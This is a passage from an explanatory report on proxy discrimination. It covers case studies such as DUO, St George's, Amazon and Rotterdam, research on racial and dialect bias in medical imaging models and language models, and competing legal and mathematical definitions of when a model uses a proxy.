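Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that, over the whole population, students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be scored as high risk. The article attributes this to how far students live from their parents, because those with a non-European background tend to stay closer after moving out.

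Age is itself a protected attribute, so the higher scores for younger students were explicit bias with respect to age. Its link to ethnicity was less obvious. Students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background, so being young did not by itself suggest one. But Holstege and colleagues found that students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents, which checking each column separately would have missed.

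The audit shows that the recorded facts could act as proxies for students' background and that this affected the scores, though the percentages by background are estimates from grouped data. It can't show whether the high-risk groups misused grants more often, because DUO knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students in the dataset whom it had checked by hand. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

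### Names and birthplaces

At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a computer program chose which applicants to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recount in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that a staff member, Dr Franglen, developed it to save work and make selection more consistent. He based it on a careful analysis of how admissions staff chose candidates, and by 1979 its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

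Adjusting a formula until it matches past decisions amounts to supervised learning by hand, with the selectors' gradings as labels. The program reproduced the selectors' prejudices along with the rest of their judgement. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it added no bias of its own and only passed on what was "already in the system".

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used the applicant's surname and place of birth as proxies to infer it. The result was an imputed attribute, an estimate of a protected attribute that the records lack. Women and applicants from racial minorities were then less likely to get an interview than others with the same academic record. The bias against women was explicit, and the racial bias was implicit in the application data. Even so, someone had built the inference about race into the program, rather than a model picking it up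 from a hidden pattern in the data.

Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and a minister told parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. About 70 percent of interviewees received an offer, so 60 missed interviews would mean about 40 lost offers a year. Collier (2020) later wrote that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he heard he had lost any chance of a professorship.

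The inquiry provides some of the strongest evidence in any of these cases, because investigators could establish how the program used each fact. Statistics about the student body would have been misleading, because they made St George's look fairer than Westminster Medical School. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster. Nobody could tell whether either figure was fair without knowing who had applied, and the forms did not record applicants' race. The commission recommended that the forms record it.

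A later study suggests names mattered at other schools too. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to gain a place, after allowing for education and some other differences. A European surname predicted success better than ethnic origin did, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of direct discrimination.

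That finding suggests that a proxy may affect decisions directly, not only as an imperfect substitute for the protected attribute. If selectors reacted to the name on the form, a minority applicant with a European surname might escape the penalty, while a white applicant with an unfamiliar name might receive it. Surnames would then help a model trained on those decisions to predict them, even if its data also included every applicant's ethnicity.

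### Words and colleges on a CV

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to review CVs and rate applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the programs were trained on CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. The programs marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Barocas and Selbst had earlier described a hypothetical employer whose records would lead a program trained on them to do much the same.

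Amazon discovered the problem in 2015, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, and edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. But the programs also favoured less obviously gendered words, such as the verbs "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs, according to the Reuters report. Amazon could not be sure that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and by early 2017 it had abandoned them.

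The bias was implicit, though the terms differ greatly in how directly they reveal sex. "Women's" nearly names the protected attribute. "Executed" is weak evidence on its own, and an employer might defend it as a sign of an active candidate. But a CV contains hundreds of words, and many weak clues together can be strong evidence.

The evidence comes from five people familiar with the project. Their accounts make a good case for proxy use, but they didn't provide a model that outsiders could test, or figures for how much lower women scored. It also isn't clear how far the programs learned from prejudiced hiring decisions, rather than favouring CVs that resembled the mostly male ones in their training data. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so it may not have harmed applicants. A lawsuit against the software company Workday concerns screening tools that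 employers did use.

A person's college can also affect what they pay for a loan. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Part of the dispute concerned the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education measure of how often a college's borrowers fail to repay their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest included this rate in the score that determined whether applicants could refinance a student loan, and on what terms.

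The rate describes other people who went to the same college, so a reliable borrower can lose points because former classmates struggled to repay. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalized this way. The document gives no figures for the size of the difference, and Earnest denies the allegations.

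The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, any racial disparity in the refinancing decisions was part of what the later model was meant to reproduce. Removing the default rate from the later model's inputs would not have removed its influence on those earlier decisions.

### Personal fields in Dutch fraud detection

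A model can also use a sensitive fact such as nationality directly, without a proxy. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which became a national issue in 2019, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to select parents for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the data protection authority and the Dutch media criticised the model for using income and whether the recipient was a Dutch national.

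Dutch equality law protects nationality, so a penalty on non-Dutch parents would be explicit bias. Nationality is also an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, because many Dutch citizens have a migration background. It is unclear how large a part the model played in the scandal, and the inclusion of nationality as an input doesn't show how much it changed anyone's score.

Far more is known about Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud, because Lighthouse Reports obtained it. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its welfare recipients, about 30,000 people, and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. The model's 315 inputs included age and sex, so it could use these protected attributes directly. About 20 other inputs concerned language, including whether a person had passed the Dutch language requirement, and were proxies for ethnicity.

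The reporters had filed public records requests for almost two years. Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it mistakenly left the individual records in the charts' source code. That let the reporters run the model on real people's data.

The researchers compared groups using the original data, then changed one recorded fact at a time. To test sex, they made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Only the sex field differed between the copies, so any difference in the scores had to come from it. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold.

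In the original data, women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only sex produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other inputs must therefore have raised men's scores or lowered women's, partly hiding the model's penalty for being a woman. Age had a larger effect. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people rated as riskier. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

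The same method showed that the model relied strongly on language skill, a proxy for migration background. When the reporters set everyone's record to poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set everyone's to good Dutch. Lighthouse Reports notes that people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal welfare nationally, while people with a Western migration background make up 9 percent. But language and ethnicity don't match perfectly. People whose records listed Turkish as their language were underrepresented in the high-risk group, and Rotterdam pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy. The city still concluded that the language fields were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

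Bias in the labels is harder to establish. Each label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, deliberate or not. Some investigations began with a random sample, others with anonymous tips or with a theme, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21 percent in a random sample. The reporters never received the labels, so they couldn't test whether the model was less accurate for some groups than others.

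Rotterdam changed the model's selection of inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it could not eliminate. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer welfare model but also had problems.

### Health costs in place of illness

Sometimes the main problem is the label. US health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that did not receive patients' race. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7 to 46.5.

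The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of need. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Cost was therefore a stand-in label, an outcome recorded in place of the one that matters, and it understated Black patients' illness even when it was recorded accurately. Descriptions of the study often call cost a "proxy" for need, but they use the word in a different sense from this report, since cost was the outcome the program had to predict.

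Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed it, since both reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

Deleting the features that reveal race would not solve the problem. Suppose a health system's Black patients average 6 on some scale of illness and its white patients average 5, but the system spends $800 per unit of illness on Black patients and $1,000 on white patients. Average costs are then $4,800 and $5,000, so an accurate model of cost gives the sicker group lower scores on average.

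If someone removed all information about race from the inputs, the model would predict the same average cost, $4,900, for both groups. Black patients' scores would rise slightly, but the two groups would wrongly appear equally ill. Because illness differs between the groups, removing all information about race also removes useful information about illness. The remedy is to train the model on a better measure of illness. It could then give the groups averages of 6 and 5, and it would need those medical features to do so.

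### Why these facts reveal group membership

The table lists the proxies and the likely social causes of their links to protected attributes. It leaves out fields that state a protected attribute directly, and health cost, which was a label. Dialect and medical images can also reveal protected attributes. Holstege and colleagues describe a 2012 ruling on part-time work, the feature in the earlier worked example. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that a pension scheme had indirectly discriminated by treating part-time workers differently, because more than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women.

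| Case | Feature | Attribute it reveals | Social cause of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US redlining | Address | Race | Segregation, through deed restrictions, refusals to sell and unequal lending |
| OXREC | Neighbourhood score, income | Ethnicity | Concentration of people with a migration background in some districts, and lower average incomes |
| DUO student grants | Distance from parents, type of education | Non-European migration background | Different patterns of leaving home and of enrolment |
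| St George's | Surname, birthplace | Race | Migration, and names passed down in families |
| Amazon | "Women's", names of women's colleges | Sex | Clubs and colleges for women only |
| Amazon | Verbs such as "executed" | Sex | Differences in how men and women describe their work |
| Earnest | Default rate of a person's college | Race | Unequal access to colleges, and unequal family wealth for repaying loans |
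| Rotterdam welfare | Dutch language skills | Ethnicity | Migration from countries where people speak other languages |
| Spanish pensions | Part-time work | Sex | Unequal division of childcare and other unpaid work |

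## Do text, images and language models carry proxies too?

Text and images can reveal race or sex as well as any column in a table, but they have no single column for that information that someone could delete. An X-ray, for example, is stored as a grid of brightness values. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 of them, and no single value reveals anything about the patient. In writing, grammar can reveal a person's background as much as vocabulary does. Amazon made its recruiting model ignore the word "women's", but filtering out words can't remove a cue that consists of a missing word, as in dialects that leave out "is" and "are".

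People may also fail to notice the cue. Someone checking a table for proxies can at least read the column names and consider which might relate to ethnicity. Even radiologists, who examine scans for a living, widely believed that the images didn't show a patient's race.

### Race in medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested that belief in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. They used three main collections of more than 200,000 chest X-rays each, as well as CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

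On chest X-rays of new patients from the same collection, the networks identified Black patients with a near-perfect AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. On X-rays from the other collections, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98, so the networks weren't relying only on patterns specific to one hospital. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The team then looked for the cue. If the networks had simply recognised body build or illness, those facts alone should predict race about as well as the images do. They came nowhere near:

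| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

Altering the images didn't locate the cue either. Clipping the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, left the AUC at about 0.95. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The network still predicted race well when the researchers filtered out the large shapes and kept only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that illness plays some part, unless the balancing left too little data to learn from.

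All of this concerns proxy capacity. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, came a little closer to proxy use. They trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer did so with an AUC of 0.86, so the network had kept information about race. But the original final layer, which made the diagnosis, may have given that information no weight.

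Gichoya and colleagues go further and conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability". Their experiments don't show this, and they acknowledge that they found no new disparities. They rely on earlier studies in which X-ray models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. A model that used race could produce that pattern, but so could one trained on diagnoses that were less accurate for some groups. Ceccon and colleagues' X-ray network, for instance, treated men and women almost alike until the researchers corrupted the labels.

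*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from the videos but predicted race less well, and their performance dropped at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, by recognising characteristics that differ in frequency between racial groups. So the signal of race may be stronger in some kinds of scan than in others, and it sometimes has an ordinary explanation.

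It is still unclear whether diagnostic models use the racial signal in X-rays. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's welfare model could change one field and see how the score changed. The same test on an X-ray would require changing the patient's apparent race without changing the signs of disease, which is hard when nobody can find the signal.

### Dialect and verdicts

With text, researchers can make that change by writing the same message in two dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams includes the words "they be feelin too real", which become "they feel too real" in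 the translation.

The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various next words. For a word x, such as "lazy", they compared the two versions:

association(x) = average of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English) ]

A positive value means the model links the word more strongly to African American English. The prompts never mention race. Dialect is the only difference within a pair, so it must cause any difference in the output. The team also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This version is less strict but closer to real use, because people who speak differently often write about different things. The results were similar.

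The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and Standard American English with psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are better evidence that dialect affects the models' judgements than of how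 much harm it would do.

Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test with Appalachian English and with text full of random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard English couldn't fully explain the results. Tweets with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

The models gave very different answers when a prompt named the group. GPT-4's five strongest associations with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its five strongest associations with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call judgements about the named group overt and judgements based on dialect covert. In the terms used for tabular data, race is the protected attribute and dialect is a proxy for it, so a check that only uses prompts naming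 race would miss the covert bias.

Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to get higher ratings, widened the gap between overt and covert associations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of overt associations rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against it.

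### Dialect in newer models

The newest model in that study dates from 2023. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 later models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short personal introductions in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. Every model rated the African American English versions as less hireable, by an average of 30 percentage points. The gap was 69 points for whether the speaker seemed educated and 77 for whether the tone was professional.

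The largest gap, for "professional", is the easiest to defend, because the word can just mean formal and a model may have learned how employers use it. The gap in hireability is harder to defend. There are few texts, though, and Törnberg built them from a list of dialect features, so they may contain more dialect than most applicants would write.

Törnberg gave the same models biographies that differed only in a person's name. All 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, but 18 also rated them as less self-disciplined. He suspects that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often. That explanation would fit the earlier contrast between overt and covert judgements, but he didn't test how the models came to behave this way.

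Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare two texts than when they rate each one alone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked three models to rate them from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models either rated each tweet alone or saw both versions together, as a recruiter might when comparing candidates. The researchers measured the gap between the two versions' ratings by Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With DeepSeek-V3, the gap was 52 percent larger on average when the model saw both tweets. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini also showed larger gaps on most traits. Some other versions of Llama showed weaker effects, and comparison didn't consistently increase their bias,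 so the finding may not hold for every model. None of the three main models was among the most advanced in 2026.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this made the bias worse for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They present this as contrary to Hofmann's finding that overt judgements are kinder, but Hofmann's prompts named African Americans, while theirs named a dialect and asked about the tweet. A model may have learned to speak well of a group without learning to do the same for how its members write.

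They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for some others, including intelligence. The results were mixed when it compared the two versions side by side.

### Associations in models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without using any hidden cue. On a standard test with questions that tempt a model to fall back on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly answered that it had too little information 98 percent of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names next to each. For groups A and B, the score is

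bias = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

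They also gave the models decisions to make. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for a secretarial post and the other for an executive one. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. Any single recommendation is defensible, since someone has to get each job, so the bias appears only over many repetitions.

"Implicit" has its psychological meaning here. The experiment shows that a model can pass a direct test for bias and still treat groups differently. It does not show that a model can identify a group through a proxy, because the prompts name the groups or use names typical of them.

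The word "black", which produced some of the strongest results, is also a problem because it can mean a colour. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a model before and after alignment, later training meant to make models helpful and harmless. The model linked "black" with negative words 64 percent of the time before alignment and 91 percent after, where an unbiased model would score about 50. But when the prompts included names associated with a race, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5 percent. The paper's explanation is that aligned models read the ambiguous word as a colour, so they don't apply whatever they have learned about avoiding racial bias. If so, the word test exaggerates the bias such models would show when judging people. This problem doesn't affect the job recommendations, which were about people.

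Researchers have since repeated the word test on other models and groups. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly but tended to pair negative words with "transgender" in both English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which used medical settings, found an average score of 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. Among the newer models in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for matching words to names in a stereotyped way, while Qwen3-30B showed little bias. These scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because matching a slang word to the kind of person thought to use it doesn't necessarily show a low opinion of that person. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively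 Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases.

### CVs with different names, hobbies and wording

Experiments on hiring most closely resemble a way employers already use language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and had it decide whether to call each applicant. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in callback rates. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

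None of the 13 later models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those gaps were not significant under a stricter statistical test. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men.

Removing names from CVs can still leave clues to ethnicity and gender, as Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each that differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. For instance, a Malay woman's CV might list Malay and a traditional drumming group, and a Chinese man's Mandarin and building computers.

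Models could infer ethnicity from these details almost perfectly, mainly from languages. Sex took several clues. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified it as the researchers added more of them, measured by the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group a program finds with how often it is right about them:

| Details on the CV | F1 for sex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
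| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

Weak proxies add up here as they did in the earlier example of part-time work, except that this model could already use the clues without being trained on the firm's records.

The details also affected outcomes. Across 18 models, CVs suggesting a Chinese man usually did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian candidates did worst. When each version competed with a CV that had no such details, the success rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the models. Asking the models for a short explanation before the verdict raised the average difference to 7.2 points, although results varied by model.

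A robotics club might suggest technical skill as well as sex, so some of the difference could reflect a reasonable judgement about the candidate. But that can't explain all of it. In a further test with four models, the CVs differed only in the languages listed, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often, even though no job in the study required a particular language. The researchers chose stereotyped details, so an ordinary CV would probably reveal less.

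Wording can have an effect of its own. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, most of them fairly old, estimated a suitable salary while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the men in all ten combinations of model and role.

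With 300 of the CVs and four of the models, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Male-associated descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. These descriptions are thus a more consistent source of the gap than an explicit statement of sex. But they don't indicate sex alone, since a "technical lead" and a "people manager" might reasonably earn different salaries regardless of sex.

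These results may be compatible with Gao's, where most models favoured women, because a model might select more women for interview and still suggest lower pay for them. The two studies also used different cues and mostly different models. A fair result on one task is weak evidence that a model will be fair on another.

### Can a language model be unaware?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis et al., 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model cannot achieve fairness through unawareness, which requires a model not to use sensitive attributes. These models learn from unstructured text, where names, pronouns, dialects and descriptions of people can all reveal those attributes. Nobody could remove all of these and still have useful text. Outsiders also know too little about how the models are made to check whether a developer had tried.

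The best reply is to apply unawareness to a particular use of the model rather than to its training. Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, give a definition that allows this, although they published it before the argument and didn't intend it as an answer. A model M with learned parameters θ is unaware if

M(X; θ) = M(X without A; θ)

where X is the input and A is any explicit mention of a social group. It doesn't matter what the model knows, as long as its output is the same with and without the mention. An employer that uses a model only to screen CVs can test this on its own applications.

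Unawareness requires a model to give each CV the same answer whichever name is on it, which is stricter than having no average gap. GPT-5.4 mini had no clear average gap between Black and white names, but only because the cases where it preferred one or the other roughly cancelled out. In another way the definition is too weak. Tan's CVs never state anyone's ethnicity, so a model could satisfy the definition on all of them and still rank Malay applicants lower for the languages they speak. The reply therefore works for a narrow task and for explicit mentions, but it leaves the proxies in place.

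### Bias from training text and bias in output

Most of these experiments, including the CV studies, Kondapally's ratings and Bai's word lists, change a cue and record how the model responds. They give good evidence that the cue affects the output, but they don't show where the model acquired the bias.

The best evidence that models pick up bias from training text comes from models trained on little else. GPT-2 and RoBERTa learned by predicting words in large collections of text, without human feedback, and they linked African American English with "lazy" and "stupid". The model in *Aligned but Blind* was also biased before alignment, at 64 percent. These associations very likely came from the text.

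Hofmann and colleagues suggest that language models learn bias against speakers of African American English from text such as web pages that mock the dialect. They argue that developers filter out openly racist passages but miss subtler ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, except with the suspect passages removed for one of them, and compare the results.

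*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Later stages of training can add a bias too. The paper also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during these stages, often give higher scores to more standard English. A language model trained on these scores could learn to avoid the dialect, or to treat it as inferior, even if its original text had been free of prejudice.

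Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that biased output doesn't always repeat past bias. American employers have historically favoured white applicants, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same, which is consistent with historical bias in its training text. A preference for Black names is the opposite of that historical pattern. The researchers suspect that developers' later training reversed the original bias, but they compared only finished models, which can also differ in training text, size and design.

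## When is a correlated feature a proxy, and when does a model use it?

Almost every recorded fact about people correlates at least weakly with their race, sex or age, so a rule against correlated features would leave a model very little data to use. Most definitions of discrimination by proxy therefore require more than correlation, but they disagree about what else is needed, so the same model can count as discriminatory under one definition and not another. The question matters in practice. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a way to identify proxies, describes companies as having to choose between a worse model and some legal risk.

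Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that auditors who rely on correlation could go "proxy fishing", trying different measures and populations until a feature looks suspicious. He imagines a feature that correlates strongly with race in the United States but not worldwide, and in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. If a company markets a hiring program worldwide but it is most popular in Atlanta, somebody has to decide in which population to measure the correlation. How much a feature reveals also depends on the other columns in the data. The language people speak at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants if the data also show which country they live in.

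A feature that correlates strongly with a protected attribute is not always a proxy for it. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the variant behind sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but a program that predicts the disease uses the test because of what the variant does, and it would be odd to call this racial discrimination. Under one remedy he cites, a feature counts as a proxy only if the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the feature is. Race predicts sickle-cell anaemia less well than the genetic test does, so the test would no longer count as a proxy.

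### Capacity and use

A feature may be called a "proxy" because it can reveal the protected attribute or because a model uses it. Tschantz thinks discrimination by proxy generally requires both. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to EU law on criteria "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. They point out that a program could probably learn to predict skin colour from photographs of faces, but not every face-recognition system trained on those photographs uses this information to anyone's disadvantage.

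*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example. A bank's applicants live in four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two mostly white postcodes, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, perhaps because both are suburbs, its rule has nothing to do with race, even though the bank could still infer applicants' race from the same data.

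A bank could also hide its use of race. In an example adapted from another of Datta's, half the applicants in every postcode are keen to borrow, and the bank offers loans to the keen applicants in white postcodes and the reluctant ones in Black postcodes. Both groups receive offers at the same rate, so comparing outcomes would reveal no problem. But the Black applicants who receive offers are the ones least likely to accept. An auditor has to examine the steps inside the bank's rule to find the problem.

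Like capacity, proxy use is a matter of degree. Some training methods give at least a little weight to any feature that correlates with the label, so an auditor who objected to any use at all would again object to nearly everything.

### One model under three definitions

In the earlier hiring example, the first firm favoured men and ignored career breaks, while the second ignored sex and favoured applicants without a break. Training on either firm's record without the sex column produces the same model, which predicts a 54 percent chance of being hired for applicants without a break and 36 percent for the rest. If the model shortlists anyone above 45 percent, it selects every applicant without a break and no others, so it shortlists 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women.

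Datta and colleagues look for a step in the model's calculation that is associated with the protected attribute and can change the output. The association must run in both directions. A postcode may reveal someone's race, but race doesn't reveal a postcode, so the full postcode is not a proxy under their definition. The answer to "is this a white postcode?" is one, because race predicts it too. They measure the association as

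association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the result of the step, Z is the protected attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the shortlisting model, the only step is to check for a career break. Knowing an applicant's sex leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about career breaks, the reverse is also 0.72, and the joint uncertainty is 1.72, so the association is about 0.16.

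Influence is how often the output changes when the step's result for one random person is replaced with the result for another. Here it changes half the time, so the influence is 0.5. Both figures are the same for the two firms. The auditor chooses how high the figures must be to count as proxy use, and a person then judges whether the use is acceptable.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, begin with a diagram of what causes what. A proxy must be a causal descendant of the protected attribute, meaning that the attribute influences it directly or through other things. It must also be a descendant that "we choose to label as a proxy", so the definition leaves room for a judgement about which influences are acceptable. A model R does not discriminate through a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

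P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means setting the proxy to a value for everyone, as in an experiment, instead of comparing people who already have different values. If nobody had taken a career break, the model would shortlist everyone, and if everybody had, it would shortlist no one. The model therefore discriminates by proxy at both firms, if sex influences career breaks and someone labels them a proxy. With this approach, we don't have to ask what would happen if a person's sex or race were different, which is hard to make sense of. Changing a name or a career break is easier to imagine.

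Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, say that proxy discrimination requires a feature that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because of its link to that group. Controlling for the protected attribute tests the second condition. At the first firm, people of the same sex were hired at the same rate with or without a career break, so breaks stop predicting hiring once sex is controlled for, and using them is proxy discrimination. At the second firm, people with breaks did worse than others of the same sex, so using the same model there isn't proxy discrimination, although it still shortlists four times as many men as women.

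The two firms get different verdicts because their labels came about differently. Sex affected career breaks at both firms, but it affected hiring separately at the first and through those breaks at the second.

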